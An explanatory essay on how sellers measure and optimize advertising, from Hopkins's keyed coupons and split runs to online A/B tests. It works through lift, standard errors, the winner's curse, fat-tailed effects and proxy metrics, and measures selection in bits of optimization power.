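# The growth of optimization power in commercial persuasion, from coupon tests to AI-run advertising

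## Advertising and how its effects are measured

Advertising is paid communication through which a seller tries to get people to buy something, or buy more of it. Merchants have advertised for centuries, but advertising became a large business only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Bagwell (2003), in the survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, links the change to railways and the telegraph, which let manufacturers produce and ship on a scale that was profitable only if demand kept up. Advertising spending in the United States has been a fairly steady 2 percent of gross domestic product since the First World War, according to Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*. The three economists, who did much of this work at the internet company Yahoo, estimate that this comes to roughly $500 a year per American. To earn that back, advertisers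 as a group need about $1.35 of extra profit per person per day, which the economists roughly guess requires four to six dollars of extra sales. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, call it an open question whether advertising increases sales by that much.

Sellers have spent more than a century looking for better ways to find out which message, shown to which person, produces a sale, and their audiences have had as long to get used to advertising. Has sellers' ability to change what people buy grown faster than people's resistance? Resistance here means any change on the audience's side that lowers its response to the same advertising, such as inattention, distrust or the use of an ad blocker. The copywriter Claude Hopkins warned in his 1923 textbook *Scientific Advertising* that a studied attempt to sell, "if apparent, creates corresponding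 resistance" (Hopkins, 2012).

It is hard to tell how much advertisers have improved, partly because most of the available numbers reflect both the seller's skill and the buyers' resistance. If 1 percent of a magazine's readers return a coupon in 1925 and 1 percent return one in 1955, the advertiser may have learned nothing, or may have learned a great deal while readers grew warier by the same amount. A seller's skill at choosing is its optimization power, meaning how rare an option as good as the chosen one is among all those available. This skill therefore needs to be treated separately from the sales that result.

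### Response rate

The simplest measure is the response rate, the share of people reached who take the action the seller counts, such as returning a coupon, clicking or buying. If 100,000 people read a magazine and 500 send in the coupon from an advertisement, the response rate is 0.5 percent.

Advertisers in Hopkins's day usually worked with the cost per reply, which is the price of the advertising space divided by the number of replies. Hopkins describes a man selling a five-dollar article whose advertisement brought replies at 85 cents each. A second writer offered an advertisement that he thought was better, but its replies cost $14.20 each. A third advertisement averaged 41 cents per reply for two years. If each had filled a $425 space in a magazine with 100,000 readers, the first would have drawn 500 replies, the second 30 and the third a little over 1,000, for response rates of 0.5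 percent, 0.03 percent and just over 1 percent. At the 250,000 replies a year that Hopkins mentions, cutting the cost per reply from 85 cents to 41 saves $110,000 a year.

Hopkins was promoting a method when he told this story. He names neither the product nor the dates, and he doesn't say whether the three advertisements ran in the same publications or in the same season. The response rate of a coupon advertisement also depends partly on the coupon itself. *The Story of Advertising*, Wood's 1958 history, quotes the writer George French, who observed in 1909 that far more people obey an instruction to detach and mail a coupon than would write to the advertiser without one.

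Hopkins also saw that replies don't always lead to sales. An advertisement may draw many people who only want the free sample, so he ultimately judged advertisements by cost per customer or per dollar of sales. The number of replies is a proxy, a quantity that the seller measures and improves in place of the one that matters. The modern counterpart is the click-through rate, the share of showings of an online advertisement that end in a click. Lewis and colleagues write that click-through rates have been very useful to software that matches advertisements with people, but that relying on them too heavily can lead to badly wrong spending decisions.

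### Lift and attributed sales

Purchases, like clicks, are an imperfect measure of an advertisement's effect, because some buyers would have bought anyway. Attributed sales are those that a seller credits to an advertisement because the buyer saw or clicked it. Lift is the extra response the advertisement causes, compared with what the same people would have done without it. If 10,000 people see a shoe advertisement and 300 of them buy, all 300 count as attributed sales. If 290 of 10,000 similar people who saw no advertisement also buy, the lift is ten sales, an increase of about 3.4 percent.

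Search advertising is a clear example of how attribution can credit an advertisement with a sale it may not have caused. Lewis and colleagues, drawing on experiments by other economists, report that a person who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine is very likely to buy shoes on eBay however much eBay advertises. If that person clicks a paid link on the way, the purchase is credited to the advertisement. Attribution can also miss sales that advertisements did cause. Online advertisements lead some people who never click on them to buy in physical shops, and a count based on clicks leaves out those purchases.

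The first error can be very large. Lewis and Rao take an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and a product that earns $30 of profit per sale. The advertisement pays for itself if it wins over one person in 6,000. But sellers try to show advertisements to people who are already somewhat more likely to buy. Lewis and Rao calculate that if those people's purchase probability is 10 percent higher, the gap between them and everyone else is 600 times the effect of the advertisement. This is correct only if "10 percent" means ten percentage points (0.10 divided by 1/6,000 is 600). If 2 percent of ordinary people would buy and the targeted group is 10 percent more likely to, the gap is 0.2 percentage points, or twelve times the effect. Even that bias would make it useless to simply compare people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't.

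### Controlled experiments and the standard error

A controlled experiment, often called an A/B test, avoids this problem by choosing at random who sees which version, or who sees an advertisement at all, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the advertising. Hopkins compared towns for the same purpose but without random assignment, and two towns can differ in many ways besides the advertising in their newspapers. Experiments on individual households existed before the internet, on cable television in a small American town, but their samples were far smaller than those of online experiments.

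Large advertising platforms now sell measurement along with the advertisements. Google's *About Conversion Lift*, a help page for advertisers, describes a tool that divides an audience into a treatment group that sees the advertisements and a control group that doesn't. Lift is the difference in purchases or other actions between the two groups. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* explains that when the company can't link a purchase to an advertisement directly, for instance because of browser restrictions, it uses a statistical model to fill in that part of the data. Google reports the result as an estimated range.

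The result is a range because chance puts a few big spenders into one group or the other, which shifts the measured difference between the groups. The standard error is roughly how far that difference would typically be from the true one if someone ran the same experiment many times. With N people in each group, it equals σ × √(2/N), where σ is the standard deviation of purchases, a measure of how widely individual spending varies.

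Lewis and colleagues fill in the formula with typical values from nineteen experiments with retailers at Yahoo. Over a two-week campaign, the average customer spends $7 with the retailer, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people spend nothing and a few spend a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and a successful one raises sales by 5 percent, or 35 cents per person. At a gross margin of one half, that yields 17.5 cents of gross profit, a 25 percent return on the campaign's cost. To measure this effect, the advertiser has to detect a 35-cent difference in average spending despite the $75 standard deviation.

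With a million people in each group, the standard error is 75 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 10.6 cents. The true effect is 3.3 times as large, so the experiment will detect it about 95% of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 34 cents, nearly the size of the effect, and the experiment will miss a successful campaign 74% of the time. In the smaller test, an estimate has to reach about 55 cents to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, so any estimate that passes overstates the true effect by at least half.

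Detecting an effect is also much easier than finding out whether the advertising was profitable. In the larger test, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 21 cents of sales on either side, so the result of spending 14 cents could be anything from losing about half the money to nearly doubling it. Real campaigns leave similar uncertainty. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the study, covers 25 field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of people. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. Lewis and Rao caution that this may not hold for small firms or new products, whose sales may vary less relative to their average. Measuring for longer doesn't help much, because although later sales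 count toward the return, each added week usually adds more noise than signal. Most analysts therefore stop counting within a month of a campaign's end.

Using a larger data set instead of an experiment is worse. In the example, seeing the advertisement explains about 0.0000054 of the variation in spending. If an overlooked difference between viewers and non-viewers, such as viewers spending more time online, explains even 0.0001 of the variation, it explains about eighteen times as much as the advertisement does.

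### Advertising elasticity

Experiments usually measure one campaign at a time. To compare brands, countries or decades, researchers mostly use advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that goes with a one percent change in advertising. At an elasticity of 0.1, ten percent more advertising goes with one percent more sales. At that elasticity, a brand that sells $100 million a year, spends $5 million on advertising and keeps half of each extra sales dollar as profit before advertising costs would break even on another $500,000 of advertising, which would bring in $1 million of sales and $500,000 of profit. At an elasticity of 0.05, it would lose half of the $500,000.

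Lift compares advertising with no advertising, while elasticity compares the current amount with slightly more. A brand can have a large lift and a small elasticity if its first advertisements produced most of the effect. Evidence of this pattern dates from around the start of quantitative research on advertising. Bagwell cites a 1912 study of mail-order data by William Shryer, who argued that each additional dollar of advertising produced fewer sales than the one before.

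Many estimates of advertising elasticity come from ordinary sales records, which can show that sales rise with advertising without showing that advertising caused the rise. A firm that advertises more before Christmas will see this pattern, and a statistical model may or may not separate the effect of the advertising from that of the season. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) pooled 872 short-term estimates from 57 studies that appeared between 1960 and 2008. Journals print large, significant effects more readily than small or null ones, and this publication selection bias exaggerates the pooled average. *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) applied newer corrections for the bias. According to MediaCat's *‘Be very pessimistic of advertising studies’*, a trade-press report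 on the work, earlier averages were between 0.09 and 0.47, and the corrected ones were substantially lower. Claims that elasticity has risen or fallen over the decades have the same weakness.

### Informing, reminding and changing a preference

Even if an advertiser could measure lift perfectly and knew that an advertisement caused a particular sale, it wouldn't know how the advertisement influenced the buyer. The sales record is the same whether the advertisement told her that the product exists or costs less than she thought, reminded her to buy something she already meant to buy, or made her want the product more.

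Economists have argued for a century about what advertising does. Bagwell describes three views. The persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, holds that advertising changes people's tastes and makes them loyal to brands, which lets firms charge more. The informative view, which gained force in the 1960s, holds that advertising reduces the searching people have to do and makes firms compete harder. The third view treats advertising as something people consume along with the product, as when a well-known label adds prestige to a coat. Bagwell thinks the evidence strongly suggests that no single view fits every market.

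Separating the informative and prestige effects of advertising takes extra information about who bought, or when. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, used information about who bought. Information about a product should mainly influence people who have never tried it, since the others already know what it is like, whereas prestige should influence both groups. He tested this on household purchases of a new brand of yogurt. The advertisements mostly affected people who had not yet tried it, so he concluded that they worked mainly by informing, as one would expect for a new yogurt.

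He and Klein (2018), in *Advertising as a reminder*, matched television and radio advertisements for the Dutch State Lottery, which has run since 1726, with online ticket sales minute by minute. They reasoned that a reminder wears off quickly, while new information or a stronger liking for lotteries should last longer than a few hours. An advertisement that reached 1 percent of the population raised online sales by about 1.7 percent in the following hour, and the effect was gone after about three hours. It was strongest close to the draw. Advertisements still raised sales right up to the deadline, when they could no longer be bringing forward later purchases, so some of those tickets would otherwise have gone unsold. He and Klein estimate from a model of ticket buying that online sales would be 15.7 percent lower without the reminders. Their interpretation depends on the assumption that only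 reminders wear off so quickly, and excitement about the jackpot might also fade within three hours. They could not estimate precisely how much the size of the jackpot added.

Someone who wanted a ticket and forgot to buy it has little reason to resist an ad that reminds them, and may be glad of it. Wariness is a more natural response to advertising that tries to change what a person wants. A rise in response rates could therefore mean that sellers have become better at overcoming reluctance, or only that they have become better at finding people who needed a reminder.

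### The methods in order of appearance

In 1905 the copywriter Earnest Elmo Calkins wrote, in a passage that Wood quotes, that nobody could predict the results of any advertising. Sellers have used the methods below either to improve their predictions or to manage without them. The dates are approximate and mark when each method came into noticeable use, not when someone first thought of it. Older methods continued alongside newer ones. Most of the methods compare what people do after seeing different versions, or variants, of an advertisement, page or offer. Motivation research and brain measurement are used instead to study why people respond as they do.

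| Period | Method | What the seller or researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| From about 1900 | Keyed coupon | Prints a code on each coupon and counts replies by advertisement |
| By the 1930s | Split run | Places two variants in alternate copies of the same newspaper issue |
| 1940s and 1950s | Motivation research | Interviews buyers at length to find reasons they don't state |
| From the 1970s | Brain measurement | Records brain activity while people look at advertisements or products |
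| From about 1990 | Mass mail testing | Mails many variants of an offer to random samples of households |
| From about 2000 | Online experiments | Lets chance decide which variant each visitor sees and logs what follows |
| From the mid-2000s | Learned targeting | Uses software that predicts from past behaviour who will respond |
| From about 2022 | Generative AI | Has software write the words and pictures and, in some systems, test and place them |

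## What optimization power means for a seller

Coupons, split runs and online experiments differ mainly in speed and cost. In all of them the seller produces several variants, measures how people respond to each, deploys the one with the best result to the rest of the audience, and repeats the process with new variants. Dmitriev (2016), in slides on A/B testing at Microsoft, describes a similar cycle of building, measuring and learning, and gives a reason for it: "we are poor at assessing the value of our ideas."

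Different steps hold different sellers back. Television advertisers have usually been short of variants. *An Integrated Procedure to Pretest and Select Advertising Campaigns for TV* (Krieger, Lodish and Hu, 2016) reports that a TV campaign typically begins with a few concepts and narrows quickly to one finished advertisement, without a reliable test of the concepts in the market. A website can produce variants cheaply but may not have enough visitors to test them. A good choice is worth more to a seller that can deploy it across more sales. If an advertisement raises sales by 1 percent and the gross margin is one half, a seller with $1 million in sales earns an extra $5,000 and a seller with $1 billion earns an extra $5 million.

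### Counting selection in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on optimization power as part of an attempt to define intelligence. Take all the options, count those that rank at least as high as the chosen one by the chooser's own standard, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that someone picking at random would do as well. The number of bits is how many times one has to halve 1 to reach that chance:

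bits = log₂ (all options ÷ options at least as good as the chosen one)

Choosing the best of two options applies 1 bit of optimization power, and choosing the best of 1,024 applies 10 bits, because 1,024 is ten 2s multiplied together. Each additional bit doubles the number of options needed.

No seller can list all the advertisements it might have run, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems. But if a seller's variants are a random sample from a larger pool, the number tested gives a good estimate, because the best of 1,023 will on average rank in the top 1/1,024 of that pool. Hopkins's advertiser, who ended up with the best of three advertisements, had about 1.6 bits of optimization power.

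The number of bits depends on the pool an advertisement is compared with. Almost any readable advertisement is extremely rare among random strings of letters. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, which is the outcomes expected from doing nothing or taking some standard action. For a seller, the sensible default is whatever its copywriters, agency or software would produce without any testing. Bits then measure only what selection adds. A seller that hires a better copywriter gets better advertisements with no more bits, because the whole pool has improved.

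A critic in the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* reasonably objected that the measure ignores resources and therefore always gives the highest score to searching through every option. A firm that tests 1,024 versions and a copywriter who writes an equally good one on the first attempt both get 10 bits, although the firm paid for 1,024 tests. A seller therefore has to track the cost of each variant separately.

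Bits also don't measure how much a choice matters. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of roulette, where no amount of intelligence helps. Likewise, if 1,024 shades of blue on a button all sell equally well, a seller who picks the one that scores highest has 10 bits by its own measure but gains no sales. Bits don't distinguish choices that help the buyer from choices that harm her either, since a seller could use 10 bits to find the clearest way to state a price or the most misleading one.

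### What the best of several variants is worth

How much a seller's sales rise for a given number of bits depends on how much the variants really differ and how accurately the seller can measure them. Suppose the true effects of the variants, compared with the current advertisement, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of t. Each test adds a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s.

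The measured effects are then more spread out than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). The highest of n measured effects is on average m times this standard deviation, where m is the average highest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of m is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.85 for ten thousand.

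Some of the winner's measured effect is luck. On average, the real part is the fraction t²/(t² + s²), the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from true differences. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, use the same fraction to decide whether a firm should adopt an idea after a test. Multiplying the highest measured effect by this fraction gives:

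expected true effect of the winner = m × t² ÷ √(t² + s²)

If t and s are both 1 percent, this is m times about 0.71 percent.

| Variants tested | Bits | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.18% | 1.09% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.55% | 1.77% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.58% | 2.29% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 5.45% | 2.72% |

The gains from testing more variants level off quickly. Going from two variants to ten adds 0.69 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.43. To double the gain from the best of 100 variants, a seller would need roughly two million, even if it could test each one as accurately as before.

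More varied ideas help much more. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 2 percent instead of 1, the best of 100 would be worth 4.49 percent instead of 1.77, because the good variants would be better and the same measurement error would hide them less. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Netflix and Stanford, proves that returns also grow with the spread of the ideas for firms that adopt every idea that tests well.

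The gain also depends on the quality of the average variant. If a typical new variant is 1 percent worse than the seller's already refined advertisement, every true effect in the table falls by one percentage point. The best of two then loses 0.6 percent, the best of ten barely breaks even, and the best of 100 still gains 0.77 percent.

Krieger and colleagues applied this reasoning to television. They asked senior marketing executives how much testing improves a campaign, and the best guess for a brand with $500 million in sales was 18 percent, or about $27 million in profit at a 30 percent margin. Since the better of two campaigns is on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean, they inferred that the profits of alternative campaigns have a standard deviation of just under $50 million. By the formula above, choosing the best of ten campaigns with a pretest whose scores correlate 0.5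 with profit would add about $37 million, before the cost of making the other nine. Krieger and colleagues concluded that, over a range of plausible assumptions, advertisers test too few campaigns. But they relied on guesses about profit from only nine executives, not on measured profits.

### The winner's curse

In the table, the best of 100 variants has a measured effect of 3.55 percent and a true effect of 1.77 percent. Each test is as likely to be too high as too low, but picking the highest score introduces a bias, since a variant is more likely to come out on top if it was lucky. This bias is called the winner's curse. If the seller ran the winning advertisement in a new test of the same size, it would on average see about half the original effect, and might wrongly conclude that customers had tired of it.

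The remedy is to shrink the measured effect before believing it, in the example by half. In practice t is unknown, but *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how a firm can estimate the spread of true effects from its own past experiments. A firm that adds up the measured gains of all its winners without shrinking them will greatly overstate its progress.

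The same curse applies when a significance threshold, instead of a ranking, selects the results. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2023 that changing a website's buttons from square to rounded raised click-through by 55 percent. The test had 919 visits, so few that only a difference of around 50 percent or more could pass the usual threshold. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three large commercial websites, with more than 1.9 million users in each test. They found increases of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, none of them statistically significant. They calculate that if the true effect were 2 percent, a significant result from the original test would exaggerate it by a factor of about 28.

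The new tests ran on different websites from the original, which no longer exists, so an exact repetition was impossible. Two of them also counted clicks on "add to cart", while the original counted clicks on a "Contact Us" button. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of two orders of magnitude, and Kohavi and colleagues think the winner's curse is a more likely explanation.

### Splitting a fixed audience

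The table uses the same measurement error for any number of variants, which requires a hundred times as many people for 1,000 variants as for ten. Most sellers have a limited audience to test on, so adding variants leaves fewer people for each one, and the variance of the measurement error grows in proportion to the number of variants.

Suppose the audience is large enough to test 100 variants with a standard error of 1 percentage point each. If the seller splits the same audience among n variants, the variance of each variant's error is 0.01n squared percentage points.

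| Variants tested | Measurement error (s) | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32% | 1.61% | 1.47% |
| 50 | 0.71% | 2.75% | 1.84% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 3.55% | 1.77% |
| 1,000 | 3.16% | 10.75% | 0.98% |

The best number of variants here is about 50. With 1,000, the winner seems to raise sales by almost 11 percent but really raises them by about 0.98 percent. This is 10 bits of selection on the seller's own measure, but about 2.6 bits when measured by the true effect on sales, because roughly one variant in six does at least as well.

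Advertisers faced this trade-off long before the internet. *Determining Sample Size for Pretesting Comparative Effectiveness of Advertising Copies* treats it as a balance between the cost of surveying more people and the cost of picking the wrong advertisement. Software now partly eases the trade-off by moving people away from weak variants while the test is still running. Fiez, Nassif and colleagues caution in *Best of three worlds* that such adaptive tests are not well understood when conditions change over time, as they commonly do in marketing. For example, a variant that happens to lead on a Monday may get most of the traffic for the rest of the week.

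A seller can gain more from the same audience by repeating the loop. Instead of testing 100 variants at once, the seller could test ten headlines on a tenth of the audience, keep the best, test ten pictures on the next tenth, and so on for ten rounds. Each variant still gets a hundredth of the audience, so the error is still 1 percent. Each round gains 1.09 percent on average, for a total of about 11 percent, compared with 1.77 percent from the single large test. The seller in effect searches ten billion combinations while testing only 100 variants.

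This works only if the gains add up and each new round has as much room for improvement as the last. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) make the first assumption in their model in *A/B Testing* and acknowledge that it is a simplification, since a good headline and a good picture may not go well together. The second is more doubtful. Sudijono and colleagues assume that in a mature testing program the average new idea has zero or negative value, because the firm has already found most of the easy improvements.

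### Why fat tails matter

All of this assumes that effects follow a normal distribution, in which an effect of 20 percent would practically never occur if the typical effect were 1 percent. Advertising effects may instead follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which very large effects are rare but still frequent enough to account for much of the total gain.

If the audience is still fixed but one variant in 1,000 raises sales by 20 percent, the advice reverses, and the seller should test as many variants as it can. A test of ten variants has a 1 percent chance of including one of these, so the expected true gain barely rises, from 1.47 to about 1.65 percent. A test of 100 has almost a 10 percent chance, and the expected gain is about 3.5 percent. A test of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and the expected gain is about 13 percent. The measurements are very poor by then, but a 20 percent effect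 still stands out because the luckiest ordinary variant scores only about 11 percent.

How much a rare variant raises sales matters as much as how often such variants occur. If it raised sales by only 5 percent, the seller with 1,000 variants would usually miss it, because several ordinary variants would score higher by luck.

In a 2018 paper, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2020 as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo and colleagues worked out how fat the tails have to be. They describe the tail by an exponent α, where each doubling of a size threshold makes effects above it 2^α times rarer. A low α means a fat tail, and the dividing line is α = 3.

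Suppose a firm cuts the number of people in each test to a quarter. The measurement error doubles, so an effect has to be twice as large to stand out clearly. Such effects are 2^α times rarer but on average twice as valuable, so each test finds 2/2^α as much value as before. The firm can run four times as many tests, so its total gains are 8/2^α times what they were. If α is 2, its gains double. If α is 3, they stay the same, and if α is 4, they halve. The firm therefore gains more from many small tests when tails are fat, and more from putting everyone into a few large tests when tails are thin and the audience is small. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that α was well below 3 for Microsoft's search engine Bing.

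Their model assumes a firm that adopts every idea that looks good. An advertiser with room for one advertisement gains less than that firm when a test turns up several outliers, since it can run only one of them. Thin tails also don't always favor a few large tests. Sudijono and colleagues used normal distributions for Netflix's experiments and still found that, if testing costs nothing, the company should test many more ideas with fewer people on each. Netflix's audience is so large that even much smaller tests would be informative. They add that the case is less clear once the cost of testing is included.

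Fat tails also change how much a seller should discount a winning result. Under a normal distribution, every measured effect should shrink by the same fraction. Azevedo and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that under a fat-tailed distribution, small measured effects should shrink almost to nothing, because typical ideas do very little and a modest success is probably luck. An extreme result should shrink hardly at all, because it is more likely to be a real outlier than an extraordinary run of luck. A seller who assumes a normal distribution will be too hopeful about modest winners and may throw away a real breakthrough.

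### Optimizing a proxy

The seller in these examples selects on sales, but few sellers can measure sales precisely enough to do that. Even the large websites in Kohavi and colleagues' study didn't have enough users to detect an effect of rounded buttons on purchases or revenue. Azevedo and colleagues report the same difficulty at Bing. Its engineers care more about long-run measures of how much people use the search engine, but those are so hard to change by a detectable amount that the engineers base most decisions on short-run measures. The short-run measures are proxies, as the number of replies was for Hopkins.

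Clicks can be as misleading as those replies. Suppose an advertiser pays 20 cents per click and makes $10 on each sale before advertising costs. A plain advertisement draws 1,000 clicks, and 5 percent of them lead to a sale, so the advertiser earns $500, spends $200 and makes a profit of $300. A second advertisement hints at a free gift. It draws 1,500 clicks, but only 2 percent of them lead to a sale, so the advertiser earns $300, spends $300 and makes no profit.

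Using a proxy can still be the right decision. Suppose the variants' true effects on clicks and on profit each have a standard deviation of 1 percent, and the correlation between them is 0.3. If the seller picks the best of 100 variants on clicks, with a measurement error of 1 percent, clicks rise by 1.77 percent on average and profit by 0.3 times that, or about 0.53 percent. If the seller instead selects on profit, with a measurement error of 5 percent, profit rises by 0.49 percent, so a weak proxy measured well does about as well as the real target measured badly. With a correlation of −0.2, however, selecting on clicks lowers profit by 0.35 percent, and the seller would see only that clicks had risen.

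Even the count of clicks can be wrong. Azevedo and colleagues mention that slowing a website down may make clicks easier for the software to detect, so people seem more engaged while their experience gets worse. Incentives inside a firm can also make passing a test a proxy for the firm's success. Sudijono and colleagues observe that individual experimenters want as many people as possible in their own tests because that makes the tests easier to pass, although the firm may do better by spreading people over more ideas. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) adds that research on A/B testing has mostly treated the experimenter as a single person and ignored this conflict.

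The more variants a seller tests, the more harm a bad proxy can do. Suppose one advertisement in 1,000 doubles clicks by promising something the product doesn't do. A seller who tests ten variants has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. A seller who tests 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and if it selects on clicks alone, it will show that advertisement to everyone.

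## Keyed coupons, split runs and mail tests

To choose the best of several advertisements, a seller has to know which one each customer responded to. Mail-order firms found out by printing a code on each coupon that identified the advertisement, and makers of soap, cereal and toothpaste, who sold through shops, copied them. Before 1920, more than a third of the advertisements in general magazines carried a return coupon, according to *The History of Copytesting*, an online account of advertising research.

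### The keyed coupon

The advertisement asks the reader to cut out a coupon and mail it in, often in return for a free sample. The advertiser changes a small detail of the return address for each placement, so a coupon addressed to "Dept. 14" can only have come from one headline in one issue of one magazine. A clerk counts the coupons for each code, and the advertiser divides the price of the placement by that count to get the cost per reply.

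The next step is to find out how many of these people became customers. Hopkins suggests a cost of 50 cents to get someone to write for a sample and 15 cents to follow up. If one in five of these people buys, each customer costs $3.25. Another advertisement might bring replies at only 40 cents, but if one in ten buys, each customer costs $5.50.

Whether $3.25 is too much depends on what a customer spends. Hopkins thought that a household germicide might sell to half the homes in the country and still lose money. A small bottle could last for years, so ten years of purchases might not repay the $1.50 it cost to win the customer.

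The number of coupons returned also depends on how easy it is to reply. In one of his campaigns, the same advertisements brought in requests for about 70 cents each by mail and 18 to 22 cents each when people could hand in the coupon at a local shop. Asking for a dime with the coupon could add 40 cents to $1 to the cost of a reply. A fair comparison therefore needs the same offer and the same way of replying in both advertisements.

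A coupon can't show whether people keep buying, so Hopkins also ran trial campaigns, each covering four or five towns and costing $3,000 to $5,000, to see whether people who had tried the sample bought more. He used smaller town tests to settle arguments inside a firm. One food manufacturer was certain that his product would be more popular in a different form. He offered a free package of the new form by coupon in a few towns, then wrote to the people who had tried it, and almost all of them disliked it. The manufacturer barely thought a second new form worth testing, but 91 percent of a few thousand women voted for it. The two tests cost about $1,000 each.

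Advertisers also learned from keyed returns whom to leave alone. One toothpaste maker found that persuading a person to start brushing cost $20 to $25, which the company might not earn back in that person's lifetime, so it stopped trying. Hopkins advised sellers to look for people who already wanted something and offer to satisfy that want. He does describe one success at changing a habit, in which a maker of canned pork and beans set out to win over the 96 percent of households that a survey had found baked their own, but he gives no sales figures. On his evidence, part of the gain from testing came from avoiding people who were hard to persuade.

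### The split run

Two coded advertisements usually ran on different dates, in different magazines or on different pages. If the March advertisement draws 400 coupons and the April one 300, the cause may be the headline, the season or the position on the page. A split run rules out date, magazine and page as explanations. The printer uses a different plate for each advertisement, so alternate copies of the same issue carry different advertisements on the same page. The version a reader gets has nothing to do with who she is, so the comparison is almost as good as a randomized one.

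In *Ogilvy on Advertising*, the agency founder David Ogilvy credits the split-run technique to Richard Stanton. Ogilvy wrote two advertisements that promised different benefits in the headline and offered the same free sample at the end. The headline that drew more requests won. He preferred this to interviews because readers saw each promise in a real advertisement, but he noted that it could compare only two headlines at a time. Each test therefore gave 1 bit of optimization power. Finding the best of 1,024 headlines in a knockout tournament would take 1,023 split runs.

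A split run doesn't show how many extra sales either advertisement caused, because every reader gets one or the other. The result may also not hold for readers of a different newspaper. *Selection of Newspapers for Split-Run Tests* (1956), an article in the *Journal of Marketing*, discussed testing in papers with low or medium circulation. All of its test runs advertised a laxative in one paper, the *New York Daily Mirror*.

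### How small a difference a count can show

A smaller circulation means fewer replies, and the number of replies limits what any of these tests can show. Suppose each side of a split run gets 100,000 copies and 0.3 percent of them bring a reply. That is about 300 replies a side. By luck alone each count will typically be off by about 17, the square root of 300, and the difference between the two counts by about 24, or 8 percent of 300. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold, the difference has to be about 2.8 times that large, or roughly 23 percent. The general rule is:

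replies needed per side = 16 ÷ (relative difference)²

Detecting a 10 percent difference between two ads takes 1,600 replies to each, or about 530,000 copies of each at a response rate of about 0.3 percent. Detecting a 1 percent difference takes 160,000 replies to each, or about 53 million copies. The two ads together would take 106 million copies, about one for each person in the United States in 1920.

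Hopkins wrote that reducing the cost of results by even 1 percent meant a great deal to some mail-order advertisers. He was right, but few of them could have measured so small a change. Even the advertiser with 250,000 replies a year would have needed more than a year of replies to detect a single difference of that size. Coupon tests could prevent a blunder like the $14.20 advertisement or reveal a great success, but they mostly could not detect small improvements.

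Hopkins also describes a magazine publisher that tried 25 letters on 1,000 prospects each before mailing the best one to five million people. Suppose 2 percent of people answer such a letter, so each test brings about 20 replies. Even if all 25 letters were equally good, the luckiest would draw about 29 replies and seem 43 percent better than average, and the full mailing would disappoint the publisher. This is another case of the winner's curse. A letter that really doubled the response would draw about 40 replies and stand out, so the test was well suited to finding one. Hopkins was closer to right when he said that the cost of a thousand customers shows almost exactly what a million will cost. With a thousand customers, rather than a thousand letters, the margin of error from chance is only about 6 percent, although another season or region could change the result by more.

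### Claims of enormous differences

The best-known number in the trade comes from John Caples, a copywriter who also learned from mail-order returns. In his textbook *Tested Advertising Methods*, first published in 1932, he wrote that he had seen one mail-order advertisement sell 19½ times as much as another of the same size in the same publication. He thought one had the right appeal and the other the wrong one. The passage, as people usually quote it, gives neither the product nor the number of orders. The counts could have been 1,950 orders against 100, or 39 against 2. With counts as small as the second pair, the true ratio could plausibly be anything from about 5 to more than 100.

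Even if the figure is accurate, Caples picked it from the many comparisons in his career because it was so large. Hopkins reports that advertising agencies sometimes kept records of the returns from thousands of advertisements for one kind of product. Suppose an agency has records for 500 such advertisements, and the better of two picked at random typically draws 1.6 times as many replies as the other. If the logarithms of the response rates follow a bell curve, the best of the 500 will draw about 20 times as many replies as the worst. The files would then contain a pair like the one Caples described, but an advertiser choosing between two drafts should expect a ratio nearer 1.6.

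One of Hopkins's own cases is more informative because he says how many attempts it took. Over five years, he and his colleagues tried more than fifty plans for one food advertiser. They found an improvement "every little while", and finally a plan that cut the cost of selling by 75 percent, making it four times as effective as the best earlier plan. This pattern fits a fat-tailed distribution of results. But Hopkins chose which client to write about, and he presumably would not have chosen one whose plans had all failed.

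### Who returned the coupons

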